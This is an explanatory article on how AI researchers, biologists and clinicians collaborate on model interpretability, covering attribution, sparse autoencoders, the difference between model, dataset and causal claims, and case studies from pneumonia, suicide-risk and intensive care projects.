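# How AI researchers, biologists and clinicians work together on interpretability

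## What interpretability offers a biologist or a clinician

Interpretability is the study of what a trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs. Much of the medical literature uses the term "explainable AI" for the same aim. In biology and medicine, the work usually pairs AI researchers, who know how to analyze a model's internals, with domain partners, meaning biologists, clinicians or other scientists who know the model's subject. An AI researcher can show that a model responds strongly to a certain gene, but rarely knows whether that is a new finding, an established fact or an artifact of how one laboratory handled its samples. Both sides hope to get a usable insight, which is a claim drawn from a model that a domain partner can act on by running an experiment, changing a decision or correcting the model.

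### Trained models and their hidden reasons

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 pneumonia patients and wants to predict which new patients will die within 30 days. The inputs are age, oxygen level and some blood tests, including C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver releases during inflammation. A learning algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, compares the function's outputs with what happened to the patients, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule about CRP, so any rule the finished model contains about it is encoded in the weights.

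This is learning by induction, from cases to a pattern. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues argue in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* that induction suits biology because living systems offer few general laws to deduce from. Living systems have many parts at several scales, change their behaviour with their surroundings, and have properties that are hard to predict from the parts. Induction risks overfitting, where a model does much worse on new data than on its training data. Researchers therefore score a model on patients who were not in its training data. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who died) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

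A high AUROC doesn't show how the model arrives at its rankings. If the model had only five weights, a person could read them to find out. Large models have hundreds of millions of weights, and each has its effect only in combination with the others, so showing someone the weights explains nothing, as *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

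### The main methods

Some models are transparent by design, so they need no extra tool to interpret them. A made-up pneumonia score might give one point for age over 65, one for a high CRP and two for low oxygen, and classify three or more points as high risk. A doctor can check the sum by hand. Decision trees and small regression models are also transparent, and biologists have built neural networks whose internal units stand for genes or pathways. But transparency depends on the reader. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) gives the counterexample of a regression with 1,000 inputs and hundreds of interaction terms, which few people would call intelligible. The paper adds that even a short surgical risk score would mean little to many patients without a doctor's help.

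For other models, the most common method is attribution, which scores how much each input or internal part contributed to one output. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common kind. Suppose the pneumonia model's average output is a 10% risk of death. For one patient, knowing only the age raises this to 14%, knowing only the CRP raises it to 16%, and knowing both raises it to 24%. Age therefore adds 4 points if it is considered first and 8 if it is considered second, while CRP adds 6 if first and 10 if second. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so age gets 6 points and CRP gets 8, which add up to the 14-point difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average.

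Attributions on an image pick out pixels, which can be hard to interpret. A counterfactual image, generated to differ from a real one just enough to change the model's prediction, is often easier. For example, if a diagnostic model outputs "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, a second model can generate a version of the X-ray with the smallest change that makes the output "healthy". If the change clears a cloudy patch in the lung, a radiologist will recognise the patch as a sign of pneumonia. If it erases the metal marker that a technician placed in the corner, the diagnostic model has probably learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

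Both methods work from inputs and outputs, whereas a probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values. It tests whether a given piece of information can be read from them. For example, one could record the X-ray model's internal values for 2,000 images and train a probe to tell which of two hospitals took each image. An AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the hospital can be read from those values, but the pneumonia output might still not depend on the hospital, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output.

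A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder, an attempt to avoid this limit, is a second network that splits a model's internal values into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has one meaning. It is needed when a model represents more concepts than it has internal units, or neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, a toy protein model might have two neurons and three concepts. A zinc-binding site gives the neuron values (1, 0), a segment that crosses a membrane gives (−0.5, 0.87), and an export signal gives (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the same value for a membrane segment and an export signal, so that value alone is not enough to tell them apart.

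The autoencoder multiplies the pair of values by a table of learned weights and sets negative results to zero. In the toy case, if each row of the table matches one concept's pair, a zinc-binding site yields 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so one feature is on and two are off. A second table rebuilds the original pair from the features, and training rewards accurate rebuilding from few active features. Real autoencoders are far larger. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes spreading the values of 480 neurons over some 20,000 nodes. The features have no names, so someone who knows proteins has to look at what switches each one on.

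Researchers disagree about whether neurons need untangling at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In response, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, or piece of text, but a larger number of them. These findings all concern language models and may or may not carry over to models of DNA or cells.

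A more practical worry is that these methods nearly always return a result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects cases in which attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responsive" brain regions because their analysis did not correct for the number of tests. An obvious precaution is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the model and see whether the result looks any worse.

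Merry and colleagues trace research on explanations to work on decision support systems in the mid-1970s, before any of these tools existed. Expert systems of that time, such as Stanford's MYCIN, which advised on antibiotics, applied human-written if-then rules, so they could explain their advice by listing the rules behind it. Neural networks have no such rules to list. Attribution filled part of the gap, and SHAP, the widely used Shapley-value software, dates from 2017. Researchers then developed foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as DNA sequences, and adapted to many tasks. *PairSAE* (2026), a study of models that predict how molecules fold together, describes how sparse autoencoders spread from language models to the protein model ESM-2 starting in 2024 and to the DNA model Evo 2 in 2025. Their use then spread to models of single cells, such as Geneformer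 and scGPT.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose attribution puts CRP at the top of the list for the pneumonia model, and someone writes on a slide that "CRP drives the risk of death". That sentence could mean any of these:

1. The model uses CRP.
2. CRP predicts death in this dataset.
3. CRP matters in the body.

To test whether the model uses CRP, one changes the CRP value, keeps every other input the same, and sees whether the output changes. The test requires only the model, not patients. However, it can create combinations that no real patient has, such as a severe infection with a normal CRP, and the model's output on those may mean little.

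Showing that CRP predicts death in the dataset requires the data but no particular model. Researchers can check whether patients with high CRP died more often, including among those held back from training, and whether CRP still improves the prediction once age and oxygen level are known. A positive result applies to these patients and might not hold for those at another hospital.

Supporting the claim about the body requires an experiment or trial in which an intervention changes CRP itself and the outcome changes with it. Otherwise the link may be due to a confounder, a third factor that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. For example, a severe infection raises CRP and can also kill. If the infection fully explains the link between CRP and death, a drug that lowered CRP without affecting the infection would prevent no deaths, even though CRP would still be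 a good predictor of them.

Attribution methods can blur the first two claims. Calculating a Shapley value requires estimating what the model would output if only some inputs were known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. The observational method uses values that usually occur with the known ones, while the interventional method draws values without regard to the known ones. Suppose a model's output is the CRP level, in standard deviations from the average, and white cell count, which the model ignores, has a correlation of 0.8 with CRP. A patient is one standard deviation above average on both. Under the observational method, learning the white cell count first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and learning the CRP adds the remaining 0.2. In the other order, CRP adds the full 1 and the white cell count adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 for CRP and 0.4 for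 white cell count, even though the model never used the white cell count. The interventional method gives 1 for CRP and 0 for white cell count.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The model reached an AUROC of 0.77. Observational Shapley values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it varies with the inputs the model did have. These values are a reasonable description of the data, but not of the model.

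An effect in a dataset can even be the opposite of the effect in the body. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recall a risk model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of complications. The pattern was real in the records because asthma patients got more aggressive care, which the model didn't take into account.

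*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested something close to each of the three claims in a cell model. Kendiukhov trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer, a model built from the gene activity of about 30 million cells, and obtained 82,525 features. About half matched a known group of genes in standard databases, such as the genes active in cell division. Kendiukhov then switched off 50 well-annotated features one at a time. The median feature disturbed the model's outputs for its own genes 2.36 times as much as for other genes, which is evidence that the model uses these features. Finally, using data from an experiment that had turned down genes one by one, Kendiukhov checked whether turning down a transcription factor (a protein that controls other genes) shifted the features tied to the genes it controls. It did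 for 3 of 48 factors, and for only 5 of 48 when the autoencoders were trained on cells from several tissues. Geneformer seems to have learned which genes are active together but very little about which gene controls which, and the feature labels alone would not have shown this.

### What domain partners want from a model

Biologists and clinicians generally want a new hypothesis, an audit of a model, or help with one patient's case from interpretability. The goal determines which of the claims has to hold, and sometimes which method to use.

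Biologists and clinicians can use a model to find hypotheses about the body. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, proposes comparing the "machine view", the data that mattered most to a model's output, with what experts already believe, and investigating where the two differ. This assumes that the model has picked up something real, and Mengaldo warns that spurious correlations can mislead scientists. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* provides a small example. The features associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are compact antibody fragments, included known stabilisers, such as certain chemical bonds within the protein, and also some amino acids that nobody had characterised. These amino acids are candidate stabilisers, and a laboratory can test one by changing it and measuring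 the nanobody's melting temperature.

Observational Shapley values help find the genes that matter because they can give credit to a gene the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real gene activity data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a type of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the true 40 than ranking by interventional values, since a gene the model dropped may be the one that affects the response. The test was relatively easy because the simulated response was a plain sum plus noise.

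An audit checks whether a model relies on something it should not. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite the pneumonia detector that John Zech and colleagues examined in 2018, which relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays. In an audit, giving credit to inputs the model does not use is misleading. In a second experiment, on loan applications, Chen, Janizek and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the inputs by interventional values. A hospital that wants to know what to remove from a model before retraining it needs interventional values.

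Help with one patient's case is the most demanding kind, because the clinician has to connect a statement about a model to a person. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain the prediction for a patient from a public heart disease dataset, whose predicted risk was about 19 percentage points below the average. The type of chest pain lowered the estimate by 15 points, the shape of a segment of the exercise electrocardiogram raised it by 14, and smaller contributions made up the rest. A cardiologist can compare these values with the chart and notice if the model has missed something, such as a drug that affects the test. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that the values can be unstable for patients near the decision boundary, where a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion. The values also don't show what to treat, because the 15 points for chest pain describe how the model reached its estimate,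 and relieving or changing the pain would not affect the arteries.

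## Choosing a question whose answer someone will use

A team should work out who will act on its findings before it picks a method. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, define an action as a decision that a person makes because of an interpretability result and would not have made otherwise. Even a correct ranking of a pneumonia model's inputs by importance has no effect on the patient if the doctor would prescribe the same antibiotic whichever input came first.

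Orgad and colleagues rate studies by how precisely they specify an action and how well someone has tested it. "These features could guide protein design" would score low on both. "Change these three amino acids and measure the melting temperature" is precise, and it counts as tested once a laboratory has made the change and found a more stable protein. They defend exploratory work, some of which later led to practical tools, but they think the field rewards other kinds of work too little. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

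### Five questions for the first meeting

The checklist that Orgad and colleagues give researchers begins with a goal, an audience and an action. A team also has to decide whether its claim is about the model, the dataset or the body. Together, these give five questions:

1. Who will act on the answer?
2. What would they do without it, and what would they do differently with it?
3. Does the answer have to be true of the model, of the dataset or of the body?
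4. What evidence would convince them to act?
5. Would something simpler do the same job?

Before running the analysis, the AI researcher can sketch two or three possible results and ask the domain partner what they would do after each. If the partner would do the same thing in every case, the team needs a different question.

The fifth question is included because other methods can sometimes do the same job as interpretability. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which plain prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. In biology, the alternative may be an ordinary regression on the same data, or a test of the model's accuracy on patients from another hospital.

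### A hospital team that asked late

In *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026) followed two data scientists at GGzE, a mental health institution in the southern Netherlands that treats about 17,000 patients a year. The team used the records of 5,044 patients to develop an algorithm that predicts whether a patient hospitalised with severe mental illness will attempt or die by suicide within a month. GGzE first wanted to know whether its records could support such a prediction, with a target accuracy of 70% to 90%. The team therefore chose extreme gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model met the feasibility goal but was too complex for anyone to interpret.

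When the data scientists presented the algorithm, clinicians told them that they wanted not just a good risk score but also the reasons a patient's risk was high, so that they could trust the score, answer for their decisions and plan treatment. Notes from a team meeting in November 2023 describe the new requirement as "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason." The team made explainability a core requirement, had one member take extra training in it, and planned sessions with clinicians to design a dashboard. When the study appeared in January 2026, GGzE had not yet put the algorithm into use. Hummel and colleagues learned the clinicians' views only through the developers, so the clinicians may have had other objections.

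The team had already interviewed clinicians about what predicts suicide and worked with them to define a suicide incident. But those conversations were about what should go into the model, and apparently nobody had asked what a clinician would do with the output.

Asking that earlier might have changed the inputs too. For example, the records had no measure of the quality of the relationship between patient and therapist, so the team substituted the number of primary practitioners a patient had during the stay. That is acceptable in a model used only for prediction, but a dashboard that listed "poor therapeutic relationship" as a reason would be misleading if the patient's psychiatrist had gone on leave.

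A standard suicide questionnaire would have given more meaningful reasons, and clinicians considered it the most promising source of predictors. However, the data scientists found a recently completed one in only 21.95% of cases. Clinicians suspected that their colleagues often filled it in only when they were already worried, in which case a model could learn to detect their worry. The team used other data in the records instead.

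Other projects have had the same gap. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, reviewed 68 papers that tried to make medical-imaging models transparent. Thirty specified the end users, and three tested the system with them. None reported studying users' needs before building the model. Since 33 of the papers had both clinicians and engineers as authors, having a clinician on the team evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone asks what the explanation is for. In cancer research, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (2026) cites a review of 69 studies by Mohamed and colleagues, which found that 73% didn't involve clinicians in designing the system.

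For teams that cannot get regular access to clinicians, Chen, Gomez and colleagues rank other ways to learn what users need. They put repeated feedback on prototypes first, followed by published sources such as clinical guidelines or studies of similar users. They rank a single survey lower, because the designers may ask irrelevant questions and have no chance to find out.

### When the question itself changes

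A clinician can often name the decision that the model should help with. This is harder in a discovery project, because biologists may learn from the data that they asked the wrong question. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations*, studied how often this happens and how teams cope. In the summer of 2017, they interviewed 16 data scientists and 6 biomedical scientists in the United States about 26 biomedical projects, ranging from the genetics of childhood asthma to predicting Ebola outbreaks. The projects involved data science in general, so the lessons for interpretability are indirect.

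Mao and colleagues sorted the interviews with a framework that Gary and Judith Olson had published in 2000 for scientists who collaborate at a distance. It has four dimensions:

- Coupling of work is how much people's tasks depend on one another. Small teams were tightly coupled and needed frequent contact, such as weekly video meetings. In large crowdsourced projects, organisers split the problem into parts that separate teams could work on alone.
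- Collaboration readiness is people's willingness to work together. Most started out keen, but small teams came to lean on a few core members. Crowdsourced projects lasted three or four months and rarely led to another collaboration, and their leaderboards encouraged teams to copy the best entry and tweak it.
- Technology readiness is whether people can and will use the tools. Teams mostly settled for whatever everyone already knew. One organiser required all teams to use Python, saw participation fall, and never required a single tool again.
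- Common ground is the knowledge and working habits that collaborators share. Most interviewees called this their main difficulty.

Common ground comes in two forms. Content common ground concerns the subject, such as what the research question is and what the variables mean. Process common ground concerns how people work, such as when they meet, who decides, and how someone proposes a change of plan.

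Projects often changed their goals. Mao and colleagues list each project's initial goal and what actually happened. Of the 26 projects, four set out to look for questions and 22 set out to answer a question they already had. A count of the table shows that 13 of those 22 moved to asking new questions, ten after finding an answer and three without one. The other nine kept their original goal. Small teams moved to new questions in 10 of 16 cases and crowdsourced projects in 3 of 6, though these numbers are too small to conclude much about team size.

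One of the 13 was a project on the causes of opioid addiction. The team first asked what addiction is, then asked about overdose, abuse and dependence, depending on what the records could establish. It eventually concentrated on morphine and on possible differences between natural and synthetic opioids. Questions changed like this for two main reasons. Shared datasets often lacked the background needed to interpret them, such as local treatment routines, so researchers discovered the data's limits only during the work. Biomedical scientists are also trained to keep looking for alternative hypotheses, while the data scientists preferred a fixed outcome to predict.

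Mao and colleagues conclude that discovery benefits when collaborators' shared understanding of what they are working on (content common ground) repeatedly breaks down while their shared understanding of how to work together (process common ground) keeps growing. If a team has agreed on how to revise its question, it can drop a poor one and keep working together. Otherwise, the team may stick with its first question, or its members may end up working on different questions without noticing.

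The evidence for this is limited because the researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and relied on people's accounts of their own projects. They did not measure either form of common ground or whether the projects that changed course made better discoveries, and they call the finding preliminary. The interviews do show that questions often change. Letting them change plausibly produces better science, but this is untested.

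In one sepsis project, biomedical scientists asked for help planning treatment resources for patients. The data scientists translated this into predicting how long a patient would live. While they were still defining mortality and dealing with missing data, their partners raised new questions about types of sepsis and stages of severity. One data scientist recalled being "lost in which model to build and which outcome we should focus on". Mao and colleagues still list this project among the nine that kept to finding an answer, so the count of 13 may understate how often questions changed.

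The second of the five questions could have helped the sepsis team. A planner who allocates intensive care beds needs to know who would benefit from one, and predicted survival is a poor guide to that. A patient may have a good chance of surviving only because of the bed, or may be likely to die even with it. Asking what the planner would do with a survival estimate would probably have exposed this problem before anyone built a model.

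The list might look like this for the later version of the opioid project and for the suicide-risk algorithm. The opioid answers are illustrative, since Mao and colleagues don't describe what the team planned to do with its results. The hospital answers follow what GGzE's clinicians asked for, except for the evidence, which is a suggestion.

| Question | Opioid project | Suicide-risk algorithm |
|---|---|---|
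| Who will act? | A researcher planning the next study | A psychiatrist or psychologist treating the patient |
| What would change? | Which two drugs the study compares | When to reassess the patient, and which risk factor to treat |
| What must it be true of? | The dataset at first, and the body in the end | The model, and also the patient if treatment depends on it |
| What evidence would convince them? | The same difference in other records, after allowing for dose and reason for prescription | A pilot in which clinicians check the stated reasons against their own assessments |
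| Would something simpler do? | Perhaps a direct comparison of dependence rates | Perhaps an alert to repeat the questionnaire |

Process common ground here can be as simple as agreeing to fill in the table again whenever someone proposes a new outcome. If the first two rows change, the old model may no longer be useful to anyone.

### A transparent model or an explained one

Once a team knows what its users need, it can decide whether to build a model that people can read or to build an opaque one and explain it afterwards. The best-known case for a readable model dates from the mid-1990s, when a US project tested whether machine learning could identify high-risk pneumonia patients, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset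 the networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

The reason was the link described earlier between asthma and lower risk. Another, less accurate program had learned it as a readable rule. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana writes that the researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner, seek help earlier and get more aggressive care, often in an intensive care unit. A model that learned the pattern could recommend sending asthma patients home, where they would not get that care.

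The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowers the risk. The researchers could have fixed that, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known to look. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake too, but the researchers could correct it by changing the weight.

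Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project with a method that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, adds up separate terms:

log odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The algorithm learns each f from the data as a curve or a small map, which a doctor can inspect. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all other terms are zero, the total is −0.85, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

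On 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each, the GA2M had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model contained the asthma effect, and its curves showed two similar patterns that the 1990s project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. If doctors confirm this, someone can delete or redraw those terms without changing the rest of the model.

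Whether to edit a term depends on how the model will be used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting costs would want the asthma effect left in, because asthma patients who get the usual care die less often. Using the same model to decide whom to admit is dangerous, because records of treated patients don't show what would happen without the treatment. The researchers could have noticed this problem without interpreting any model, by asking doctors how hospitals treat different patients, but they asked only after a readable rule had surprised them.

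Some researchers think that choosing a transparent model often loses no accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that readable models can match neural networks when the inputs are structured and meaningful in themselves, as lab values are. The pneumonia results fit this view, as do the hospital readmission results in the same paper by Caruana and colleagues, where the GA2M scored 0.7833 and the best opaque model 0.7835. The GA2M had over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, but doctors could still look at the few that contributed most to one patient's risk.

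Images and DNA sequences are harder because a single pixel or DNA letter means little alone. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) notes that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on such data, but that explanations added to a finished model are approximations and can mislead. Rudin and a co-author cite image models with built-in interpretability constraints that lost little accuracy, so a transparent design may be worth trying even for such data.

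A reasonable policy is to train a readable model first and switch to an opaque one only if it is better by a margin that matters to the user. At GGzE, which worked largely from structured records, this would have given clinicians something to react to early. The readable model is useful even if the team ends up using the opaque one, because it can reveal problems in the data that both models have learned. It won't reveal all of them. For example, the program that found the asthma rule had missed the chest pain pattern.

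### Is the wish for an explanation a symptom?

A team can also rely on testing instead of an explanation. In *Is model interpretability a code smell?*, Jesse Johnson, who advises drug companies on data and AI, suggests that the demand for explanations may be a sign of a badly designed process. Programmers use "code smell" for a pattern that hints at a deeper problem, even if it isn't wrong in itself. On this view, people ask why a model made a prediction because they are using the model at a step that requires information the model doesn't provide. An explanation added afterwards may then be only a plausible story that hides this problem.

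Johnson draws a parallel with phenotypic screening, in which researchers choose drug candidates by their effect in a laboratory test, such as whether they kill cancer cells, without knowing which protein they bind to. Finding the protein is difficult and expensive, so companies have adapted the later steps to work without that information. Johnson would like drug developers to treat biological foundation models the same way, but admits not knowing exactly what the new process would look like.

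The argument is convincing when a cheap and reliable test can check the prediction. If a model ranks 500 compounds and a laboratory can test the top 50 in a week, the test results matter more than how the model ranked them. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in particle physics. Once physicists have thoroughly validated an algorithm that labels collision events, they don't need a reason for each label, but they do need to understand a system that steers an experiment or one they hope to learn from.

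That last case covers most discovery projects where interpretability is of interest. A biologist who wants to know why some nanobodies resist heat cannot get the answer from a list of accurate predictions. The explanation is the result the biologist wants, so no change to the process would make it unnecessary. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) goes further, arguing that scientific work almost always requires some degree of explainability, even for prediction, because scientists need a reason to trust a model outside the range of its training data.

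Hatherley and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate medical model could do more good than an opaque one if doctors understand it. An accurate output doesn't help a patient until a clinician interprets it and acts on it, and experts are more inclined to reject an algorithm's advice if they find it opaque, even when it has performed well. This is a claim about what may happen in some cases, and they cite no trial in which the less accurate model led to healthier patients. They also accept an argument against banning opaque models, which is that doctors already use treatments they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium works is still uncertain. Hatherley and colleagues also mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other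 fields.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, add a legal objection. They want interpretability alongside empirical testing because court precedents on medical negligence fit badly with a system whose recommendations carry the same weight as a human's instructions. A drug with an unknown mechanism raises less of a legal problem, since a doctor still decides whether to prescribe it.

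GGzE's clinicians took both sides in this dispute. They rejected a proposal to let the algorithm choose which patients should get the suicide questionnaire, but they accepted a narrower use of one part of it. The software would track the emotional tone of the daily notes that staff write about each patient. If the tone declined and there was no recent questionnaire, it would prompt a clinician to complete one. This alert needs very little explanation, because the clinician then makes their own assessment and a false alarm wastes only the time that takes. The full risk score doesn't include a clinician's assessment, and a clinician who wants to lower a patient's risk still has to know what is raising it.

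## Why the two sides misunderstand each other

Developers can misunderstand what clinicians need even when they ask early. At GGzE, the developers learned only after building their algorithm that clinicians wanted reasons as well as a score. A hospital team in Zurich involved clinicians from the start. Both sides agreed that the predictions needed explanations, but the clinicians still found some of the explanations useless.

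### A year in a Zurich intensive care unit

*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the Zurich project from October 2020 to December 2021. The neurological intensive care unit at University Hospital Zurich has 12 beds and treats about 1,200 patients a year. Some have had an aneurysm burst and bleed into the space around the brain. In the following days, part of the brain may lose its blood supply, a complication called delayed cerebral ischaemia (DCI). The new system was meant to estimate a patient's risk of DCI over the next 48 hours.

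The model averages two scores, one based on facts known at admission, such as age and the severity of the bleed, and one based on blood tests repeated throughout the stay. The developers trained it on 143 patients, 48% of whom had DCI. Its AUROC was about 0.75, which is well above chance but low enough that a doctor could reasonably disagree with its predictions.

The research began with a survey of 95 physicians and nurses, 89% of those invited. Their average intention to use the system was 6.37 out of 7. A focus group of three clinicians and three developers then discussed what an explanation should contain. One senior physician said that doctors would have to see within minutes whether a high score made sense and whether to order an emergency scan, because these patients can deteriorate very quickly.

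The team designed a prototype screen with this in mind. It showed the current risk, a curve of the risk over time, and Shapley values for the inputs. A bar chart showed the values for the admission facts, and a heat map showed those for the blood tests, with one row per test and colours for how much that test raised or lowered the risk at each moment. Bienefeld and colleagues held 11 interviews. Four were about explanations in general, and in the other seven, clinicians thought aloud as they looked at the prototype.

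One senior physician looked at a patient with a risk score of 0.8. The overall score and the contributions from the admission facts made sense to the physician, but the heat map did not help: "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The physician had noticed that the risk was high on 30 November and wanted to know what staff had done that day, whether they had taken a CT scan, and whether the patient had developed DCI. The physician also asked whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull. Even a heat map that described the model perfectly would not have answered these questions.

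### Three disagreements about explanations

From 117 pages of transcripts, Bienefeld and colleagues drew three contrasts between developers and clinicians.

The developers thought clinicians needed model interpretability, meaning an understanding of what the model was doing, so they chose Shapley values. The clinicians looked for clinical plausibility, meaning that an output makes sense given what they know of the patient and of medicine, regardless of how the model works. A model that relies on a shortcut can produce a plausible score, and an accurate description of a good model can look absurd to a doctor. Developers need interpretability to find errors and biases, while a doctor who has a few minutes to decide on a scan mostly needs plausibility.

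A developer can notice this mismatch by watching what a clinician does after seeing an explanation. In Zurich, clinicians opened the patient's electronic record in separate software to look for the history, scans and test results that would put the score in context.

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites two surveys in which physicians wanted to know which clinically relevant inputs a model used, what setting it was designed for, what its output implied for the patient and how uncertain that output was. The paper also describes an algorithm that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles very well, provided the photographs were good. A doctor who knows this can ignore the output for a blurry photograph, and understanding the mathematics wouldn't change that decision.

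One developer trusted the system's inputs because "the model chose the most relevant factors to make accurate predictions". Clinicians treated the predictions as one piece of evidence and gave more weight to examining the patient. If a patient can no longer move an arm, for example, that may matter more than any blood test, but the system couldn't take it into account. One resident physician asked for a field for entering such findings so that the system could combine them with the other data.

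A developer may assume that the dataset contains everything important. To test this assumption, the developer can ask a clinician, "What would make you overrule the score?" If the answer is something that isn't in the dataset, the clinician has relevant information that the model lacks.

**New or established knowledge.** The developers saw finding unknown patterns as the point of machine learning, but clinicians said they would trust the system only if it relied on clinical studies and evidence-based medicine. A resident accepted two standard severity grades as reasons for a high risk but was suspicious of a high white blood cell count, which "could just be a random correlation". The worry was sensible because the developers had selected the inputs from about 60 candidates using only 143 patients.

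A senior physician had the same doubt about creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. But the physician then wondered whether the machine might be right, in which case "we would discover a new biomarker". So one person can want both kinds of knowledge. *Explainable AI in medicine* (Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes, 2025) attributes the difference partly to the setting. For emergencies, it recommends short explanations that use only clinically verified information. Later in a patient's care, a system could also point out unverified patterns for researchers to investigate.

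Insisting on established knowledge can make a tool less useful. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a study of a sepsis warning system whose alerts had to be delayed until patients had symptoms, because clinicians didn't trust them before then. The delay gave up much of the benefit of an early warning. Biologists in search of hypotheses may be closer to the Zurich developers on this point, since a pattern that only confirms what they already know is of little use to them. A team can find out which view its members hold by showing them a surprising input and seeing whether they ask how to test it or how to remove it.

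These findings all come from one hospital and one system. The only developers were a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers, so their answers may reflect their personal views more than those of their profession. Bienefeld and colleagues also designed the prototype that they asked clinicians about. They recorded what people said about explanations but, unlike some trials, did not measure whether explanations made clinicians' decisions more accurate.

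### Why "what if" questions can mislead

Many designers have proposed "what if" tools, in which the user changes an input and sees the new prediction. Bienefeld and colleagues saw the appeal but warned that such a tool could mislead clinicians on the question about mannitol, because the team's model had learned only correlations between inputs and DCI.

Suppose a patient has high creatinine and a risk score of 0.80. A doctor types in a normal creatinine value, and the score drops to 0.70. The new score is an estimate for a different patient, who resembles this one but has normal creatinine. But the doctor wants to know whether treatment to lower creatinine would reduce this patient's risk. As with CRP in the pneumonia example, it might not, because a confounder such as dehydration could account for the link between creatinine and DCI.

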